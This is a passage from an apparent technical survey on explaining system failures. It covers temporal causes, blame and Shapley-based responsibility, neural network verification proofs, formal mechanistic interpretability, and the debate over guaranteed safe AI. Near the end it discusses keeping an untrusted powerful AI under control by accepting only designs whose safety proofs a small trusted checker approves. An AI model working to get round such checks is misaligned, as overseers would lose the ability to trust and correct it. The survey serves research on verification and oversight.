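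The minimal temporal reason is the set of all input sequences that produce the effect, so it is the same for every run in which the effect occurs. In one benchmark, an error follows if a signal is on at step 0 or step 1, and the minimal temporal reason is that whole condition. In the recorded run, the signal was on only at step 0, and CORP gives that alone as the cause.

The braking robot shows the same difference. Suppose a person is in the way at step 0 only, both sensors are down at that step, and contingencies are switched off. The definitions then give:

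| Design | Minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the violation | Temporal cause | Minimal temporal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | {person, camera down, lidar down} | at step 0, a person is present and both sensors are down | at some step, a person is present and both sensors are down |
| planner needs both sensors | {person, camera down}, {person, lidar down} | at step 0, a person is present and at least one sensor is down | at some step, a person is present and at least one sensor is down |
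| override added | {person} | at step 0, a person is present | at some step, a person is present |

All three kinds of explanation distinguish the designs and show that the sensors are irrelevant in the robot with the override. The override itself does not appear in them, because they can include only inputs.

Checking whether a given set of inputs or a given temporal property is a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether an alternative run is a minimal contrastive explanation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Model checking for linear temporal logic is also PSPACE-complete, so these checks are no harder in this sense than finding the violation. Checking that a set of inputs is minimal is at least as hard, and the paper proves only a doubly exponential upper bound for it, although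 the introduction states that this problem is PSPACE-complete too.

On 11 small benchmarks, a prototype found minimal temporal reasons in about 12 to 13 milliseconds, compared with 72 to 81 milliseconds for CORP's causes. Finding minimal sets of inputs took 1 to 7 seconds. The tools compute different things, so these times do not show that either is better. The researchers also had to write each system into the prototype by hand.

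### A model of the whole system

Every method in this section needs a finite-state or timed model of everything that could affect the violation. Each bit of memory can double the number of states, so a controller with 20 bits may have about a million states, a thousand times as many as the largest system in CORP's tests. Engineers can sometimes use a smaller, abstract model, but they then have to show that causes found in it are also causes in the real machine.

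The robot's model is small because it treats the camera as a single equation, c = x and h. The bit h records that the camera was not working, and the tools can establish whether that mattered. If the camera's software failed to recognise a person in a clear image, the model could not explain why.

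## From a cause to a blamed component, and how much blame

After an accident, someone has to decide which part to repair, which supplier pays, or which operator loses a licence. A list of causes is not enough for these decisions, because an investigator has to establish separately that a component broke its contract, that the breach caused the violation, and that the component or its maker deserves blame.

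*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses an example from the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying an airliner, which then goes into a dive. He broke the rules for pilots, but the dive happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a part. He could lose his licence for breaking the rules, while causing a fatal crash could lead to prison. Blame also depends on facts such as what a person knew, intended and could foresee. A person can be to blame even if their actions were not a direct cause, for example because they were responsible for someone else's conduct.

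### Replacing the faulty part of a trace

Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer developed a way to test whether a component's breach of its contract caused a system failure. As Datta and colleagues describe it, the analyst keeps the longest beginning of the faulty component's trace that obeys the contract, replaces the rest with correct behaviour, and checks whether the system still violates its specification. If the robot's camera reports correctly at steps 0 to 3 and misses a person at step 4, the analyst keeps the first four reports and replaces the miss with a correct one. The corrected run may continue past the end of the log, and Gössler and colleagues point out that the analyst may not know in advance how much of it to examine.

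A set of faulty components is a necessary cause if correcting all of them, and no others, removes the violation. It is a sufficient cause if the violation remains after correcting every fault outside the set. The table applies both tests to the robot's two broken sensors, assuming that the planner and brake respond to the corrected readings.

| Design | Minimal necessary causes | Minimal sufficient causes |
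|---|---|---|
| original | {camera}, {lidar} | {camera, lidar} |
| planner needs both sensors | {camera, lidar} | {camera}, {lidar} |

The choice of test could decide a lawsuit if different companies made the sensors. In the original design, each company can argue that its sensor's fault would have done no harm if the other sensor had worked, so a court that required each fault to be sufficient would hold neither company liable. With the stricter planner, each company can argue that the robot would have failed to brake anyway because of the other sensor's fault, so a court that required each fault to be necessary would also hold neither liable. The court can avoid both results by considering the two faults together.

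*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems* (Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2019) combines both kinds of test in one framework, intended for debugging, resilience to errors and settling liability. The framework is language-theoretic, so a specification is a set of permitted sequences of values. Each component has such a specification, and if all components meet theirs, the system must meet its own requirement. The analyst has only the specifications and the trace, not the code.

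Fault mitigation analysis tests whether correct behaviour by a set of components would have prevented the violation despite all the other faults. Fault manifestation analysis tests whether the set's recorded faults would have caused a violation even if every other component had behaved correctly. Mitigation analysis helps decide which part to make more reliable, and manifestation analysis helps determine what harm one supplier's fault could do on its own. The framework lets analysts choose which alternative runs to consider, so they can compare definitions or assume different kinds of fault for different components.

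### Whether the other parts may react

An analyst who corrects one component also has to decide how the others respond. Suppose we correct the original robot's camera but keep the rest of the log. The planner then receives a report of a person and still gives no order, which violates its contract. The brake stays off, so the camera does not count as a cause, even though the real robot would have stopped with a working camera.

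Datta and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a counterexample in which an early version of Gössler's method missed causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affects another's. To be safe, later versions overestimate how much of the log the faults could have affected, then replace that portion with what would have happened if the faulty components had behaved correctly.

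For the robot with the override, the verdict on the sensors depends on how the analyst reconstructs the run. Suppose we correct both sensors, and the planner orders braking.

| What the analyst assumes about the override | Does the robot brake? | Are the sensors a necessary cause? |
|---|---|---|
| it keeps its recorded output, o = 0 | yes | yes |
| it and the brake together obey the contract b = p | yes | yes |
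| it follows its actual equation, o = p | no | no |

Only the last row describes the real machine. Dimitrova and colleagues' framework would need a contract like b = p, which the recorded run satisfies. If the override's contract were o = p, the robot could fail to brake even when every component met its specification, and the framework rules out that possibility. An analyst with only the contracts and the log would therefore blame the sensors.

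### Programs as causes

In *Programs as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) object that Gössler's early method cannot construct runs in which faulty components interact with the others differently than they did in the log. They propose running the components' programs instead.

The main example in *Program Actions as Actual Causes* is a login protocol. A user asks three notaries to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a server, and accepts the key if at least two of them agree. An attacker intercepts the user's request and replies with the attacker's own key, which all three notaries falsely confirm. The user sends the password to the attacker, who uses it to enter the account. A second user also exchanges messages with the server that the protocol does not allow, but these have nothing to do with the attack.

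The paper finds the causes in two stages:

1. Find a minimal beginning of the log that is enough to recreate the violation. It may stop at a different point for each program, but it must preserve the order of each program's actions and messages.
2. Remove actions from that beginning and replace the values they returned with arbitrary ones. If the violation occurs whatever those values are, the removed actions were unnecessary except to let other programs continue. A minimal set of remaining actions is a cause.

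The second stage explains the role of the third notary. The user waits for three replies, so the third has to arrive, but its content is irrelevant once two notaries have lied. The definition therefore gives three independent causes, each containing the attacker, the user, the server and a different pair of notaries. Each notary belongs to two of the three causes. Every violation of a safety property provably has at least one cause of this kind, provided that the property does not depend on the order of unrelated actions in different programs. This excludes race conditions, where the order itself may be the cause.

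To assign blame, Datta and colleagues compare each program in a cause with its "norm", the program that the protocol prescribes. The first user helped to cause the violation but followed the norm, and is therefore not to blame. The server deviated by answering the second user, but everything it did as part of the cause matches the beginning of its norm, so they call it a harmless deviant. The second user broke the protocol but did not cause the violation. This leaves the attacker and the notaries as candidates for blame. Datta and colleagues add that a full account of blame would also need to model intentions, knowledge and foresight.

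Their definition for whole programs also gives useful results for the robot. Here each part is a program, a broken sensor is a program that always reports 0, and a violation occurs when the brake program writes b = 0 while a person is present. A cause is a minimal set of programs that produces the violation whatever values the other programs send. The norms are the parts' own equations, except that a sensor should report correctly and the override should always output 0.

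| Design | Independent causes | After removing programs that follow their norms |
|---|---|---|
| original | {camera, lidar, planner, brake} | {camera, lidar} |
| planner needs both sensors | {camera, planner, brake}, {lidar, planner, brake} | {camera}, {lidar} |
| override added | {camera, lidar, planner, brake}, {planner, override, brake} | {camera, lidar}, {override} |

In the last design, the two broken sensors together are enough to keep the brake off, and so is the override alone. The method identifies the override as a cause even though its recorded output was harmless, because the analyst runs the override's code on inputs that did not occur. An engineer has to remove both causes, which again means fixing the override and at least one sensor.

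This approach requires the analyst to have the code. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the programs of malicious agents may be unavailable, leaving only evidence of some of their actions. Designers of security protocols can instead ensure that any deviation that causes a violation leaves public evidence. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) extends Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, to check such designs automatically. The designer writes "case tests", each describing one way a violation can arise, with variables for the parties to blame. The tool then checks whether the tests always identify the right groups of jointly accountable parties, however many parties take part in the protocol. The paper applies the tool to several protocols, including one for electronic voting.

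Morio and Künnemann treat the fact that a party deviated from the protocol as the possible cause, because an action can contribute to a violation and still be harmless. They do not try to identify every dishonest party, which would be impossible because a dishonest party may behave exactly as the protocol prescribes.

### Responsibility, blame and shares

To measure how much blame each component should bear, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(1 + k) for a cause that needs at least k other changes to make a difference. Bertossi applies it to diagnoses, but it applies equally to the violation itself. Each sensor's miss has degree 1 in the original robot, where no other change is needed, and 1/2 with the stricter planner, where the other sensor must work too.

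Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose a technician leaves the camera broken, expects the robot to meet a person, and believes the lidar will work with probability 0.99. In the original design, the broken camera matters only if the lidar fails too, so the technician's degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. With the stricter planner, which needs both sensors, the camera has degree of responsibility 1 if the lidar works and 1/2 if it fails, so the technician's degree of blame is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.995. The technician is far more to blame with the stricter planner, even though the camera's responsibility in the recorded run is higher in the original design.

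The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, measures something else again. It divides a total among players according to what each contributes to the groups they might form. Let v(C) be 1 if restoring the components in the set C makes the robot brake, and 0 otherwise. With n components in all, the value for component a is a sum over every set C that does not contain a:

```
Shapley(a) = Σ  |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!  ×  ( v(C ∪ {a}) − v(C) )
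```

One can obtain the same number by restoring the components one at a time, in every possible order, and finding the fraction of orders in which restoring component a makes the robot start to brake. In the original design, the robot brakes when the first sensor is restored, while in the stricter design it brakes when the second is. In both designs, each sensor is therefore decisive in one of the two possible orders, so its value is 1/2.

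| Measure | Original design | Planner needs both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| degree of responsibility of each sensor's miss | 1 | 1/2 |
| technician's degree of blame for the broken camera | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| Shapley value of restoring each sensor | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The measures disagree because Shapley values are shares of a fixed total, while degrees of responsibility need not add up to any particular number. If restoring every component prevents the violation and restoring none does not, the Shapley values always add up to 1, so two sensors with interchangeable roles must receive half each. An engineer can tell from the degrees of responsibility, but not from the Shapley values here, how close a single repair comes to preventing the violation. But if two suppliers have to split one bill for damages, the Shapley values determine each supplier's share, which degrees of 1 and 1 do not.

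With more components, the measures can also rank them differently. The degree of responsibility uses only the smallest set of other changes. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a component that is decisive for just one group of three therefore ranks above one that is decisive for hundreds of groups of four. The Shapley value takes all the groups into account.

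### Who could have forced a different outcome

These calculations assume that an analyst can tell whether a set of repairs would have worked. In a system that runs over time, that depends on what the other parts do after the change. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) models this as a game. The system consists of states and permitted moves between them. Each actor, such as a software module, controls a group of states and chooses the next move in each of them. A set of actors has value 1 if it can force the system to avoid the forbidden states whatever the other actors do. An actor's responsibility is its Shapley value in this game.

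In one example, three people operate the switches that lead a train into a station with one closed platform. Alice can steer the train to the open platform alone, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Alice's share of the responsibility is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each. (Their degrees of responsibility would be 1, 1/2 and 1/2.) These shares are forward responsibilities, which cover every possible run, so they are useful before an accident.

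Backward responsibility explains a particular counterexample. For a given set of actors, the method works as follows:

1. At every state on the counterexample that the set does not control, delete all moves except the recorded one.
2. Let the set choose the moves in its own states, and let an opponent choose them everywhere else.
3. Give the set the value 1 if it can still avoid the forbidden states, and 0 if it cannot.

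Repeating this for other sets of actors gives the values needed for the Shapley formula. The first step, called engraving, makes the other actors repeat their recorded choices until the run leaves its recorded path. After that, they may react.

In the paper's example, Rebeca chooses the glass for a window that Ada and Julia may throw rocks at. In the recorded run, Rebeca installs normal glass and Ada breaks it. Rebeca's responsibility is 2/3, because tougher glass alone would have prevented the break, and Ada and Julia have 1/6 each. Julia has a share even though Ada broke the window, because Julia might have thrown a rock if Ada had not. The measure reflects an actor's power to prevent the result, and a court would not necessarily accept it as a measure of guilt.

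Julia's share also depends on the pessimistic assumption that everyone outside the set tries to break the window once the run leaves its recorded path. Under the optimistic version, actors cooperate in all states off that path, and only states on it can have responsibility.

For the robot with the override, this assumption determines which part is most responsible. Suppose each sensor can either report the person or not, and the override can either cancel a braking order or let it through. In the recorded run, there was no order to cancel. Under the pessimistic assumption, a correct report achieves nothing unless the override also belongs to the set, so the override's share is 2/3 and each sensor's is 1/6. Under the optimistic assumption, the override lets the new order through, so each sensor's share is 1/2 and the override's is 0. The pessimistic version is more informative here because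 the real override would have cancelled the order.

The optimistic version also gives a strange result for the stricter planner. If the camera reports before the lidar, correcting the camera takes the run off its recorded path, and the lidar is then assumed to report correctly. The camera therefore gets all the blame and the lidar none, although both are broken and the robot needs both to work.

The override has a share of the responsibility only because we gave it a choice. As built, it always cancels, and a state with only one possible move has no responsibility. To hold a deterministic component responsible, an analyst has to describe what it could have done instead, much as a contract does.

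### Computing the shares

Even deciding whether an actor's share is above zero is NP-complete for a safety rule under the pessimistic assumption. Computing the exact share is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets of actors, which doubles with each added actor. The time needed for each set grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Baier and colleagues report experiments indicating that the calculation is feasible for large systems with few actors.

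They therefore propose three ways to group a program's states into actors:

- By module. Several modules may be able to move in the same state, so the method adds a scheduler that first chooses which one moves. Each state then belongs to one actor.
- By the value of a variable. In one example, two people have to drive from Malmö to Västerås between 8:00 and 20:00. Grouping states by the hour shows that only the decisions at 8, 9, 10 and 13 o'clock matter, so the navigator can sleep the rest of the time.
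- By action. The method splits each state into a series of smaller ones, so that the analyst can test separately whether allowing a particular action makes a difference.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* extends the theory to rules such as "eventually reach the charger" and "reach the charger infinitely often". Deciding whether a state has any responsibility remains NP-complete under the pessimistic assumption, but there are fast algorithms for both kinds of rule under the optimistic assumption.

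For "eventually", testing each state by itself is enough. Suppose changing the moves in several states would lead the robot to the charger. In the last of these states on the new route, the robot leaves the recorded path for good. The recorded path already leads to that state, so changing only the move there is enough.

This argument fails for "infinitely often", because the robot may need to change two decisions, one to reach the charger and another to get back to where it can make the first decision again. Baier and colleagues prove that in any minimal group of two or more states, exactly one state provides the route through the goal, and the others lead back to that state. Their algorithm searches for this structure in polynomial time.

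The paper also presents an algorithm that finds the responsible states by successive refinement, without computing their exact shares. It improved performance by several orders of magnitude on large models with few responsible states. A case study combined it with grouping to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

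## What can be proved about a neural network, and at what size

If the robot's camera relies on a neural network that misses a person in a clear image, an investigator has to look inside the network for an explanation. A network is a set of known equations. Each unit computes a weighted sum, b, of values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, often max(0, b), called ReLU. Solvers can therefore prove statements about networks much as they do about circuits and programs, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network.

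### Turning a question into constraints

A network verifier takes a network, a range of permitted inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, then searches for a permitted input that gives an unsafe output. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, describe a common procedure:

1. Write every weighted sum as a linear equation, and write the permitted inputs and unsafe outputs as upper and lower bounds.
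2. Ignore the ReLU functions for now, and ask a linear-programming solver for values that satisfy the equations and bounds. If there are none, no violating input exists.
3. If the solver finds values, check whether they also obey the ReLU functions. If they do, they include a violating input.
4. If they do not, choose one unit and split the problem in two. In the "active" case, b is at least 0 and the unit outputs b. In the "inactive" case, b is at most 0 and the unit outputs 0. Repeat the procedure on each case.

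The splits form a tree. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists, and the tree becomes a proof once each leaf contains evidence of its contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them reduces to a false statement such as −1 ≥ 0. The weights, called a Farkas certificate, are the evidence stored at the leaf, and a checker can test them with simple arithmetic.

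Suppose a network with one unit computes y = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1), where both inputs are between 0 and 1, and y is unsafe if it is at least 0.5. In the recorded run, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8, so y = 1.8. If asked whether a violation is possible, a verifier could return this same input. Anyone can confirm the violation by running the network, but an investigator who already has the recorded run learns nothing from the verifier's answer about why the output was unsafe.

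To explain the violation, we can ask which part of the input guarantees it. Lock x1 at 1, let x2 vary, and search for a *safe* output, meaning y below 0.5. Writing b for 2·x1 + x2 − 1, the two cases have these certificates:

| Constraint | Weight in the active case | Weight in the inactive case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − y > 0 (the output is safe) | 1 | 0 |
| y − b = 0 (active case only) | 1 | – |
| −b ≥ 0 (inactive case only) | – | 1 |
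| b − 2·x1 − x2 + 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 − 1 ≥ 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | **−0.5 > 0** | **−1 ≥ 0** |

Both sums are false, so no safe output exists while x1 = 1. Therefore, x1 = 1 is a sufficient reason for the violation. It is minimal because, with nothing locked, the input x1 = x2 = 0 gives y = 0.

The fact x2 = 0.8 is not a sufficient reason. If we keep x2 at 0.8 and set x1 to 0, then b = −0.2 and y = 0, which is safe. A single input can refute a proposed reason, but proving that a reason is sufficient requires covering every input consistent with it.

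The certificate also shows a range of x1 values that guarantees the violation, whereas the sufficient reason mentions only the recorded value of 1. The active sum is 0.5 below zero and x1 has weight 2, so x1 could fall by 0.25 before the contradiction disappeared. Any x1 of at least 0.75 therefore guarantees the violation.

### Proofs that another program can check

Network verifiers are complicated programs, and most use rounded arithmetic, so they can make mistakes. They used to provide no evidence when they reported that no violation exists. Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce proof trees and tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

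The proofs also contain lemmas, which state bounds that the verifier derived without splitting. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its input b is also at most 5, even if the previous bound on b was 7. A tighter bound may show that a unit is always active or always inactive, so the verifier does not need to split on it.

Trusting a proof requires trusting the program that checks it. According to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), there seems to be only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and it is restricted to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations. The paper's own verifier, also called PICID, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that a separate program called Carcara can check. Carcara has not been formally proved correct, but it is much smaller than PICID and uses exact arithmetic.

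Over 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. In the one case where PICID gave a wrong answer, the proof showed which steps might have caused the error. When a certificate fails PICID's own test, the tool marks that step as a "hole" for another solver to fill, so a reader can see which part of the proof is missing. The proofs do not cover the preprocessing that turns the network into constraints. They also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network may round its numbers.

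### Smaller proofs

Verifiers save each bound they derive in case it becomes useful later, so their proofs contain many lemmas that are not used to derive any contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes these lemmas. It finds the bounds used in a leaf's certificate and keeps the lemmas that established them. It then does the same for the bounds that those lemmas use, and deletes every lemma it never reaches.

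The second step uses the slack in a certificate. In the paper's toy network, the weighted sum at one leaf is −2. Replacing one derived bound with the looser original bound raises the sum to −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof does not need that lemma. The algorithm removes lemmas in order of their contribution to the sum, smallest first, and stops when removing another would use up the slack. This minimises the number of lemmas that each certificate depends on, but not necessarily the size of the whole proof.

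The table gives the average number of certificates per proof, including those for lemmas, before and after both steps.

| Networks | Hidden units in each | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 82% |
| handwritten digits (CORA benchmark) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 82% |
| certificates for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 69% |
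| text classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 82% |
| robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 69% |
| wine classification | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 37% |

For ACAS Xu, average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8. Smaller proofs also need less memory. The original tool solved 123 of the 180 problems and ran out of memory on the other 57. With the first step alone, it solved 151 and never ran out of memory, but the other 29 exceeded the five-hour limit.

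Even after minimisation, a proof about a robot controller with 32 hidden units contains about 8,000 certificates, so nobody could read it the way an engineer can read the robot's five-step proof tree. The readable part of the explanation is the statement that the proof supports, such as "x1 = 1 guarantees an unsafe output".

Another way to shorten proofs is to simplify the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) merges units that have similar values. Suppose two units always output between 0.4 and 0.5 on the permitted inputs, and feed a unit in the next layer with weights 1 and 2. The simplified network deletes both units and adds an unknown amount between 1.2 and 1.5 to the next unit's sum. For every permitted input, its output is a range that contains the original network's output.

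The complete proof shows that the simplified network is safe and that its ranges cover everything the original can do. If the verifier finds a violation in the simplified network that the original does not share, the algorithm makes the simplified network more detailed and tries again. The paper describes work in progress and leaves the experiments for later.

The same method could certify sufficient reasons. If every output of the simplified network is unsafe while some inputs are locked, the original network's outputs are unsafe too. But the simplified network's wider ranges may include safe outputs that the original cannot produce. The method would then miss some reasons and return others that contain more inputs than necessary.

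### Which units are enough

Sufficient reasons can also consist of a network's internal parts. A circuit, in this sense, is a subset of a network's units or filters that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour (a filter is a group of units that looks for the same pattern across an image). To test a circuit, they usually use activation patching, replacing the values of all the other parts and checking whether the output stays roughly the same. Most methods do this for a limited sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a network verifier to cover continuous ranges instead, with three kinds of guarantee:

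- **Input robustness.** The other parts have fixed values, such as zero. For every input within a given distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by no more than a set tolerance.
- **Patching robustness.** The input is one of the chosen examples. The circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every combination of values that the other parts can take when the full network runs on some input in a given region.
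- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in one of four senses.

To check input robustness, the method pairs a copy of the circuit with the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier to search for an input on which their outputs differ by more than the tolerance. To check patching robustness, it gives the circuit and the full network separate inputs, and the full network supplies the values of the parts outside the circuit.

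The paper explains minimality with a toy network whose inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1. Its six parts compute v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, and v6 = 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1, so it equals x2. Each set of parts below also computes x2.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular part breaks the circuit | {v1, v6} |
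| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | {v1} |

The set {v1, v2, v3} passes the second test because removing v2 or v3 alone changes the output, but removing both leaves v1, which works by itself.

The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and removes each part in turn, restoring it unless the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still works. Repeating this until no single removal succeeds gives a locally minimal circuit. A binary search needs far fewer calls to the verifier but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

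With sufficient reasons for a trace, one pass like this gives a subset-minimal result, because locking more facts can never remove a guarantee. With circuits, however, adding a part can make a working circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must pass both robustness tests together, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of values from different inputs in the patching region counts as possible. The last condition is demanding because units in a real network respond to the same input, so many mixtures may never occur.

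If these conditions hold, the smallest circuit is the smallest hitting set of the network's blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. The same relation connects repairs with sufficient reasons, and diagnoses with conflicts. A program can therefore search for small blocking sets and use them to calculate a lower limit on the size of any working circuit.

The researchers tested input robustness on four vision networks. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on about three images. A circuit "passed" if the verifier confirmed it for the whole range of inputs around those images.

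| Network | Parts | Ordinary circuits: average size | Ordinary circuits that passed | Certified circuits: average size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 units | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
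| aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary method took less than a second per circuit. Every certified circuit necessarily passed, because the algorithm removed only parts that the verifier allowed. The ordinary circuits often failed close to the images that researchers had used to find them. Adding one to three parts on average was enough for a guarantee.

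Stronger guarantees can make a circuit much less informative, because a circuit that includes nearly the whole network does little to narrow down a cause. When Hadad and colleagues extended the guarantee from inputs within 0.01 of the digit images to inputs within 0.05, the certified circuits grew from about 16 to 29 of the network's 31 units. With patching robustness, the CIFAR-10 circuits contained an average of 66 of the 72 filters.

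The classification experiments also used only images that the networks had classified correctly. One could apply the same method to a wrong answer, but a certified circuit would show only which parts of the network are enough to reproduce that answer, not which of them an engineer should change.

### Proofs based on an understanding of the network

Circuits can also make proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but the length of this proof grows exponentially with the length of the list. A proof that uses knowledge of how the network finds the largest number can skip most of these cases, although it usually guarantees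 a lower accuracy than the network has.

The researchers compared many proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees. This gives a way to measure how good an explanation is by how much it shortens a proof without weakening the guarantee too much. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors that the explanation did not account for. A proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these allowances accumulate from one step to the next.

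Another option is to replace the network with code that can be verified. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method that analyses a network trained to add numbers and produces Python code that does the same job. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers only the code, so it applies to the original network only if someone shows that the two always give the same output.

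### Limits of size

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, even when the specification only sets upper and lower bounds. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. Verifiers rule out nearly all of these without checking each one, but their running time is still exponential in the worst case. Marabou solved 108 of 189 problems on the 1,750-unit digit network within five hours each, and at most 122 with proof minimisation.

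Explanations need many such calculations. Testing whether a set of input values is a sufficient reason takes one call to the verifier, and finding a minimal reason by unlocking inputs one at a time takes one call per input, or 784 for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) shows that for ReLU networks with inputs of 0 or 1, deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Checking a cause under the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

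Verifiers that do not produce detailed proofs can handle larger networks. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, one of the leading ones, and their traffic-sign network has about 273,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has more than 3,600 times as many. PICID's proofs cover only ReLU units, while language models also use smooth functions, which no finite number of linear cases can represent exactly. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to benefit as verifiers improve.

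Verification requires an exact specification, and faster verifiers would not supply a missing one. "If a person is in the way, brake" is exact for the robot because the variable x records whether a person is there. The camera's network receives only pixels, and no one has a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a person. Researchers therefore often verify a substitute, such as "the answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of this one". A network can satisfy that rule and still miss the person in all of those images. For a chatbot, "do not mislead anyone" is even harder to formalise, since true statements can mislead out of context.

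### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Despite these limits, some researchers want proofs to play a central role in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

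The strongest argument for this approach is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful but untrusted AI system could propose a design with a proof that the design is safe, and people could accept the design only if a small, trusted program approved the proof. They would not have to understand the network that produced the design and the proof. *Provably Safe AI* goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

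Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He first objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only bugs in the program, not whether the landing would succeed or a transistor would fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. He also argues that proofs of real-world safety would be so valuable that we should already see examples if they were close to practical.

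His second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need data about the body's starting state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain has taken years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, similarly argues that the biology required is far beyond current knowledge. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

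A reader replying to Dickson accepts some of his criticism of the boldest claims, but objects that he replaces the actual proposals with much more ambitious ones. No one has to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser will not make certain listed pathogens. Engineers can also design machines to be easy to verify, which is simpler than proving something about an arbitrary existing machine.

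The reply is convincing for narrow rules of this kind, because someone can write down exactly what the machine must not do. It does not answer Dickson's objection to broader guarantees. A synthesiser that blocks every pathogen on a list may still make a dangerous unlisted one. Proving that it will never contribute to harm requires a definition of harm that covers every possible use of its products.

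Such a proof could still help investigators after an accident. As with inductive validity cores, they could list the assumptions the proof used about the world model, a sensor or the computer that ran the program, and test each against the accident record. If every assumption held, the specification did not rule out the harm.

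## Neural controllers treated as black boxes: which parts of the scene caused the failure

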